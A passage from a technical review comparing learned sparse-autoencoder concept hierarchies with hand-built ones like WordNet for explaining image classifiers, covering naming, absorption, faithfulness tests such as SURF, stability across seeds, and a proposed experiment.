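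This arrangement suits attribution because, like removing the parent's direction from the child's, it keeps parent and child from counting the same evidence twice. However, the features that come first are the ones most useful for rebuilding activations. Snow fills large parts of many pictures, so it could come early without being more general than "husky" in any taxonomy. The objective also doesn't specify which early feature a later one belongs to, so Wittenmayer and colleagues add the co-activation graph.

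A matching-pursuit SAE chooses features one at a time. It picks the direction that best fits the activations, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Later features depend on earlier ones, but the order need not run from general to specific. Suppose the dictionary contains the overlapping directions $(1, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "husky", and the photograph's projections are 8 on "dog" and 8.2 on "husky". The method picks "husky" first and then "dog", with a coefficient of only 1.44.

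In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) build a concept tree explicitly. They start from a network trained with human labels for a few broad concepts, then look for finer concepts within the network's representation of each broad one. An earlier method, Concept Splitting, found one additional level of concepts this way. Multi-Level Concept Splitting adds another level by giving every feature its own small dictionary of finer features, so "apple" might have "red apple" and "green apple" beneath it. These finer features can become active only when their parent is active.

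Under this rule, a child never appears without its parent, so the co-activation share is 1 for every link, whether or not the link makes sense. Co-activation therefore can't test such a hierarchy. A sensible test has to use labels that the training didn't include.

Hill and colleagues did this by holding back labels for concepts they expected to find. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On rendered kitchen scenes, the finished model averaged 0.80 for ingredients such as "apple" and 0.79 for variants such as "red apple". On four other datasets, the averages for the first discovered level ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. These averages leave out discovered concepts that matched no held-back label at 0.7 or better, so they don't show how much of the tree was meaningless.

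With the additional level, classification accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the shallower model's on all five datasets. But the method needs human labels at the top, so it extends a human hierarchy downwards instead of replacing it.

### Names and human categories

SAE features don't come with names. A person can name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most and describing what they have in common, but naming thousands of features needs an automatic method. The usual method compares the feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for a list of words and uses the closest word as the name.

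This fails for the later features of a Matryoshka SAE, because they contain only what their parents leave out. In the concept foundation model, a feature for baked potatoes got the name "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Wittenmayer and colleagues fix this by adding the parents' directions before looking for a word:

$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{w}\; \cos\Bigl(b + v_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} v_i,\; t_w\Bigr)$$

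where $t_w$ is the vector for word $w$ and $b$ is a constant vector from the SAE. In practice they also weight each direction by how strongly the feature is typically active. If the text vector for "husky" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, its cosine with "husky beyond dog" is only 0.6. Adding the "dog" direction gives $(1, 1)$, and the cosine rises to 0.99.

The names were tested by asking GPT-5-mini whether the ten concepts reported for a photograph were in it. GPT-5-mini judged the names correct 42.8 percentage points more often than randomly drawn ones, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 points for two earlier SAE methods. People's descriptions of the features were also closer to the assigned names than to random names, though this is an easy test to pass.

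Naming features reintroduces human categories, because a feature can only get a name from the available word list. Wittenmayer and colleagues built their list from common English words, a filtered set of 40,000 words rated for concreteness, multi-word expressions and frequent words from image captions. If a network groups sharks with whales and dolphins, the nearest word may be "fish" or "whale", and either would hide the grouping. In Concept Flow Models, a language model names each node from the list of classes below it, so the name summarises the class labels and may miss the visual similarity that brought those classes together.

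Features can also get plausible but wrong names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues named FaCT's features by matching each one to words whose CLIP scores were high when the feature was. For the basketball picture, a feature for people in sports shirts was named "rugby" and one for limbs was named "flexible". Each name was the best of three suggestions, so a person had already helped choose it. Someone who saw only the names might conclude that the classifier had detected rugby.

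Adding the parents' directions can also make mistakes in the hierarchy harder to notice. If the graph wrongly makes "snow" a parent of "husky", the naming step adds the snow direction too and may return "sled dog", which would fit both the pictures and the feature's place under "snow".

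## Testing learned hierarchies against hand-built ones

A wrong link between concepts can look right when their names are plausible, so a learned hierarchy needs tests that don't rely on names. It must meet five conditions to replace a hand-built hierarchy. People must recognise what its concepts mean. General concepts must sit above specific ones. A specific concept must be active only when the concepts above it are active too. A second training run must find much the same concepts, or "dog" in one explanation won't mean the same as "dog" in the next. Finally, the scores must match what the classifier computes.

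WordNet meets the first two conditions because people wrote it that way. It meets the third if labels supply the activations, since every picture labelled "husky" is a picture of a dog. It meets the fourth because it doesn't change when someone retrains a network. Only the fifth condition is as uncertain for WordNet as it is for a learned hierarchy.

### Seven measures of a concept graph

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, turn most of these conditions into measurements. Their hierarchies run from general to specific, which includes is-a links but also looser ones, such as "tennis racket" under "tennis". The basic measure is the coherence of a feature $f$, which they call its monosemanticity score:

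$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_f(x_i)\,a_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_f(x_i)\,a_f(x_j)}$$

Here $a_f(x_i)$ is the feature's activation on picture $x_i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine between two pictures' embeddings. A feature that responds only to huskies should have a high score, because huskies look alike, and one that responds to all dogs should have a lower score. The other six measures concern links:

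- Abstractness: the share of links in which the parent is less coherent than the child.
- Sibling similarity: how alike the pictures are that most activate the children of one parent.
- Implication: how often the parent is active when the child is.
- Dominance: how often the parent is at least as active as the child, when both are active.
- Refinement: how often at least one child is active when the parent is.
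- Correlation: the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, over pictures where at least one child is active.

Grandien and colleagues checked the first three measures against the ImageNet class hierarchy, treating a picture's class membership as a binary feature. Abstractness was 0.94, coherence 0.69 and sibling similarity 0.86. These results support using the measures, but they don't compare ImageNet's hierarchy with a learned one, because the features came directly from the labels.

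High abstractness alone is also easy to achieve. Suppose two pictures of huskies have an average similarity of 0.8, two pictures of trucks also 0.8, and a husky and a truck 0.3. A parent that covers huskies and trucks equally has a coherence of about 0.55, so it counts as more abstract than both its children. Any parent that mixes unlike things scores well on this measure, and only sibling similarity can show that its children are unlike.

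### What six kinds of SAE produced

The researchers trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings of captioned web photographs. The embeddings came from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from pictures without text) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that accepts images). Each SAE had about 6,144 features and kept 64 of them active at a time. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy, but for the other five kinds, the researchers linked features using Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighted co-activation rule with a threshold of 0.9. They then removed very small fragments, features with hundreds of children, and links that a longer path already implied.

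The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the number of links divided by the number of features that have a parent.

| SAE | Structure imposed in training | Features in the graph | Features at level 3 or below | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | none | 2,120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| EWG-SAE | separate groups with different sparsity | 974 | 3 | 3.2 |
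| ArchMSAE | nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 1.8 |
| ActMSAE | nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| H-SAE | 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MP-SAE | matching pursuit | none | none | none |

Most of these graphs have only two substantial levels, while WordNet has 14 above the ImageNet classes. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP, probably because its step-by-step fitting rarely selects similar features together.

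The plain TopK SAE scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, even though it was not trained to form a hierarchy. It scored badly on dominance, correlation and refinement. ArchMSAE, the Matryoshka design that Wittenmayer and colleagues also use, had better co-activation but learned mostly abstract features, and its abstractness score was close to chance. ActMSAE, which learns to reconstruct the embedding from 64 features, from 128, and so on up to all of them, produced the deepest graph and the most consistent co-activation.

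Part of that depth may consist of near-copies. About 1,700 of ActMSAE's features on CLIP had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, measured by the pictures on which each was active. Near-copies raise the refinement score because when one is active, the other nearly always is too. The difference in coherence between parents and children was also clear only between the first two levels.

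H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its design activates 32 parents for each picture and one child under each, so parents and children always appear together. But its abstractness score was near zero, while a random hierarchy would score 0.5. The parents were fairly coherent (one responded to kitchens and living rooms), but the children responded to pictures with nothing obvious in common. This may be partly because the design forces a child to activate under every active parent, even when none fits. An SAE can therefore pass the co-activation tests without learning a meaningful hierarchy.

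The results were similar for all three networks, which suggests that the trouble lies in how SAEs learn rather than in the embeddings.

Individual branches show details that the averages leave out. One ActMSAE branch groups kinds of bird under "birds" and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also includes angels, presumably because they have wings. Another branch has a "pool" node whose children are swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions, and the shared word brought together pictures that look nothing alike. Someone who read that "pool" contributed heavily to a classification of "billiard table" would think of water. Sibling similarity may not flag the node either, because it is computed from embeddings, which may place the two kinds of pool close together. It would be better to measure similarity with a second network that had never seen text.

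An automatic method gave a third branch the name "asheville". The branch centres on birds flying against an open sky and has children for the moon, plants and other birds. This looks like the co-occurrence error that made "snow" a parent of "husky". The proposed remedy was to count patches instead of pictures, but the CLIP and DINOv2 SAEs had only one embedding per picture.

### Summing scores when features absorb each other

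Grandien and colleagues identify absorption as the main obstacle. In its hard form, "dog" switches off when "husky" is active. They also describe a soft form, in which both are active but "dog" weakens as "husky" grows stronger. In every kind of SAE, many parent features became less active as their children became more active. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption.

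The earlier directions, $(1, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "husky", can illustrate how this affects attributions. In this example, a "dogsled" score weights the "dog" activation by 2 and the "husky" activation by 1. Three photographs have the same dog component, 8 along the first axis, but increasingly strong husky markings.

| Activations | Amount of "dog" | Amount of "husky" | Score of "dog" | Score of "husky" | Sum |
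|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 12 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| (8, 3) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| (8, 6) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

The "husky" direction partly overlaps with the "dog" direction, so the more strongly the SAE activates "husky", the less it activates "dog". In the third photograph, "dog" is not active at all. Its score falls from 12 to 0 across the three photographs, although the evidence along the dog direction is 16 in each. A deletion test would not reveal the problem, because removing the "dog" feature from the third photograph changes nothing. The score of 0 correctly describes the feature's effect but understates the evidence for the dog concept.

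Adding the scores of a node and everything below it fixes this. The "dog" branch totals 17.5, 19 and 22, which matches the "dogsled" score each time, however the SAE splits the contribution between the two features. Branch totals are therefore safer to report than single-node scores for a graph with absorption.

They work only if the graph contains the link, and absorption tends to delete it. "Husky" has a total activation of 17.5 over the three photographs, of which 7.5 falls where "dog" is also active. The weighted co-activation share is therefore 0.43, far below the threshold of 0.9, so "husky" leaves the branch and the "dog" totals go back to 12, 8 and 0. The clearest huskies then give the least evidence for "dog". Lowering the threshold would keep the link but also add more false links.

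When a child feature has several parents, its attribution is counted more than once, the same problem that affected pooled pixel scores. The average child in the ActMSAE graph has two parents. Even if each feature is counted only once under each ancestor, sibling branches can share features, so their totals may not add up to the parent's total. H-SAE is the only design in the table that gives each child a single parent, but its children have no clear meaning.

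### SURF: adding concept scores back up to the output

Branch totals also assume that the scores of the individual concepts are right. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper at the CVPR conference in 2026, test this with a method called SURF. They take the concepts and importances that a method reports, add them up, and compare the result with the classifier's real output. For class $i$, the predicted logit is

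$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, u_{ik}$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the concept's importance for the class. The formula has nothing to train, and it resembles what a reader does when weighing up a list of concepts.

Two errors summarise the comparison over $C$ classes, each averaged over pictures:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

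If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the explanation implies 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the probability error is 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Both errors cover all classes, whereas earlier tests covered only the predicted or correct one. Covering all classes matters for superclasses such as "dog", whose probability depends on the scores of every breed.

Kumar and Ahuja also checked whether the tests themselves were sound. They built an explanation that must be perfect, using the weights of the classifier's last layer as concepts and importances. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound test should report worse results at each step. They compared SURF with the tests that came with two older methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, on a ResNet-50 that classifies Caltech-101 images. For the older tests, the table shows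 how often the reconstructed output had the same top class as the classifier's output.

| Explanation | SURF, logit error | SURF, probability error | ICE's test, same top class | ConceptSHAP's test, same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 2.70 | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the original classifier on the result. It doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect when they are random. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small network to rebuild the activations, and in this version it scored the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, though its probability error barely separates the last two.

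The same ResNet-50 was then used to benchmark seven methods, with five concepts per class. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative factorisation, and CDISCO uses singular value decomposition.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
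| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The last four methods have larger logit errors than the fully random explanation, whose error was 3.17 on the same network. The SAE did best on this network, but MCD did better when a different network predicted attributes of faces, with a logit error of 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the SAE. On a third task, estimating age, the SAE's explanations were off by 3.67 years on average.

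One cause is that most of the methods learn concepts from images of a single class. Concepts learned from huskies describe a pug badly, so the score for "husky" is inaccurate whenever the image shows something else.

The benchmark penalizes methods whose importances were never meant as weights. In the earlier example with 2 units of fur and 1 of snow, the weights 3 and −1 give the correct logit of 5. CRAFT reports shares of variation, which have no sign. If fur and snow vary equally, those shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and using them as weights, as SURF does, would give a logit of 1.9. The shares still correctly show that fur matters more than snow, but they would mislead anyone who adds them up through a hierarchy, so the strictness is appropriate for that purpose.

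Using more concepts did not reliably improve results. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE gained little or got worse on at least one measure, and the SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was ahead with few concepts and MCD with many, which limits the earlier finding that HU-MCD led on deletion tests.

SURF covers flat lists of concepts at the classifier's last layer, where the only remaining computation is a weighted sum. It doesn't test whether a parent concept's score is faithful, and its formula doesn't apply to earlier layers, where concepts interact before the output.

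### Whether the same directions come back

A faithful set of concepts is still a poor replacement for WordNet if the next training run produces a different set. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this for vision models. They trained the same SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible:

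$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k \cdot d'_{\pi(k)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all pairings of the $n$ directions. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, stability was only about 0.5. In one run, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run, where the closest direction had a cosine of 0.58. Older factorisation methods were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

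An average cosine of 0.5 doesn't establish that half the concepts return and the other half are new, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it as a first approximation. Four pairs with cosines of 1, 1, 0 and 0 average 0.5, but so do four pairs with cosines of 0.5 each, in which no concept returns intact. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, which would be 50 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. Comparing hierarchies requires that kind of figure, because a node either has a counterpart in the next run or doesn't.

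*Archetypal SAE* addresses this by making every direction a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A direction might be 0.7 times the activation of one husky patch plus 0.3 times that of another. This prevents training from placing directions in regions without data. The paper reports that the method is as stable as older ones without losing reconstruction accuracy, provided the directions are allowed to stray slightly from the data.

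Work outside image classification suggests that the differences between runs may matter less than they seem to. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. Unstable features were mostly rare and had little individual effect, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across runs. The paper describes rare features triggered by surface forms, which suggests that it studied language models, so image networks may behave differently.

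A small example shows why this matters for grouping. Suppose one run finds the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another finds $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The best match for each direction has a cosine of 0.8, and both pairs span the same plane. For activations of $(3, 8)$ and class weights of $(2, 1)$, the first run gives scores of 6 and 8, and the second gives 15.84 and −1.84, but both pairs sum to 14. If a hierarchy groups the two directions under one parent, the parent's total is the same for both seeds, even though the individual scores change and one switches sign.

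That depends on the links recurring as well, and Grandien and colleagues don't settle whether they do. They found that the size and shape of their graphs hardly changed between runs, and took this as a sign that the learned structure isn't sensitive to training. The TopK graph had 2,120 features on average, with a standard deviation of 42. But two graphs can have the same number of nodes and share no concepts, and H-SAE's graph has exactly 6,137 features in every run because the design fixes the number. Similarly, in *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, a summary measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable across retrained networks even when individual SAE directions did not recur across seeds.

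A direct check would be to match the features of two runs and count how many links in one run reappear between the matching features in the other. If half the features had a match and matches were independent, both features in a link would have matches only a quarter of the time.

### Fixing the hierarchy and learning the vectors

Some researchers avoid the problem by taking the hierarchy from people and only its representation from a network. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from WordNet. The vector for a class is the average CLIP embedding of its pictures, and the vector for a more general node is the average of its children's vectors. The dictionary then contains the difference between each node and its parent, so the vector for "husky" is a sum along its path:

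$$a_{\text{husky}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{dog}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{husky}} - a_{\text{dog}})$$

To explain a photograph, the method starts at the root and picks the child whose difference vector best fits the part of the embedding still unexplained. It then repeats this among that child's children until it reaches a class. Ordinary matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary at every step and may select both "animal" and "vehicle" for a photograph of a cat. The method follows several promising paths at once, so one early mistake doesn't decide the result. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the amounts found along the path.

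This design solves two of the earlier problems. A child can't be active without its parent, so there is no hard absorption. Like "husky beyond dog", the difference vectors also keep parent and child from counting the same evidence twice, provided each difference is perpendicular to the parent.

Nguyen and colleagues found that these differences are nearly perpendicular to the parents in CLIP, while randomly paired vectors are not. This is weaker evidence about WordNet than it appears, because if a parent is the average of its children, the dot products between the parent and the differences sum to zero over those children, even for an arbitrary group of classes. Shuffled groups would have been a better comparison than random pairs.

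On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, the method recovered the concepts on the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods, with competitive classification accuracy. Its lead was largest when there were only a few training images per class. However, the test counts a concept as correct if it lies on WordNet's path to the true class, and only the methods that search along paths use the structure of those paths. The result therefore shows that the method follows the hierarchy well, but not whether the hierarchy suits the network. For example, a photograph that the network places between "shark" and "whale" must still go under either fish or mammals. The researchers acknowledge that a poor hierarchy can produce incorrect explanations.

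Nodes with two parents also complicate scoring. The method chooses one route per photograph and counts any valid route as correct, so one husky might pass through "canine" and another through "domestic animal". The average score of "canine" over all huskies would then depend on how often the method chose each route.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIL-CBM, which uses only two levels. A language model sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 categories such as "dog" and lists features for recognising each class and category. The network predicts the category from a layer of general concepts and the class from a layer of specific concepts. During training, one penalty encourages both layers to attend to the same part of the picture, and another encourages the two predictions to agree.

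With a ResNet-50, HIL-CBM classified 75.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 72.0 per cent for LF-CBM, an earlier single-level model. Xie and colleagues credit the hierarchy, because giving LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy only to 72.1 per cent. But in their ablation, HIL-CBM also scored 72.0 per cent without its two penalties and joint training stage. This suggests that having two levels added nothing by itself and that the gain came with the penalties and joint training. Repeating that training with classes shuffled among the categories would show whether the gain depends on a meaningful grouping.

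The two levels can also contradict each other. The table compares the category that HIL-CBM predicts from general concepts with the category of the specific class it predicts, on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species.

| | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Category predicted from general concepts is correct | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| Category of the predicted class is correct | 87.8% | 84.3% |
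| The two categories agree | 84.4% | 89.6% |

The model identifies dogs more reliably by predicting a breed and then moving up the tree than by detecting general dog features. On about one in six ImageNet images, a user would see an explanation for one category next to an explanation for a class from a different category.

Fifty people rated explanations for 35 ImageNet pictures on a five-point scale. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for helping them understand the classification and LF-CBM averaged 2.85, with nearly identical figures for how accurate the explanations seemed. The raters could not see what the model had computed, so the accuracy rating measures plausibility. HIL-CBM also does not link its general concepts to its specific ones. A hierarchy of classes connects the two lists, but the concepts themselves are not connected, so the score for "black and white fur" cannot be added to the score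 for "fur".

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a hand-built hierarchy with a learned one using the same classifier and attribution scores. Nguyen et al. and Xie et al. build new classifiers, Kumar and Ahuja test concepts without a hierarchy, and Grandien et al. don't attribute a classifier's output.

Such an experiment would need to vary the concept directions and the links between them separately, since the two usually change together. One set of directions would come from labelled pictures of WordNet concepts and the other from an SAE, both for the same layer of one existing classifier. Each set would get three kinds of links: WordNet's, those of the co-activation rule, and a shuffled version with the same number and sizes of groups. To apply WordNet's links to the SAE features, researchers could assign each feature to the WordNet concept whose pictures it separates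 best. One attribution method would score all six combinations on the same photographs.

At the last layer, removing a set of features changes the logit by exactly the sum of their scores, regardless of how they are grouped. SURF's setting is therefore suitable for comparing the two sets of directions, but not for comparing links, because every set of links would get the same result. Comparing links requires using an earlier layer, where concepts interact, and calculating each group's score as a unit, for example with Owen values.

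The main test would measure how well the group scores predict the change in the class score when the experimenter removes small and large sets of concepts. Setting the concepts' amounts to zero could create activations the network never produces, an objection Kumar and Ahuja raise against deletion tests in general. Substituting amounts from other photographs would reduce that risk, though it can still create odd combinations. The experimenter should also use the same photographs to explain superclasses such as "dog", since a learned grouping might work for "husky" but not for "dog".

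Repeating the whole experiment with several SAE seeds and several retrained classifiers would show which branch totals persist. To test whether the nodes are meaningful, researchers could ask people to sort new pictures into them without seeing their names, so that a good name couldn't make a bad group seem coherent. Computing time is not a major obstacle. Grandien and colleagues trained all their SAEs in about 65 hours on one graphics processor and spent about 225 more on evaluation, although computing Owen values for many photographs would add to that.

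If the learned links predicted the classifier better with both sets of directions, that would be evidence that WordNet groups concepts differently from the network. If the SAE's directions did better under all three kinds of links, researchers could keep the human hierarchy and replace only the vectors attached to it. If the shuffled links did as well as the others, neither hierarchy would have made the scores more faithful, and researchers would choose between them by which one people find easier to read.
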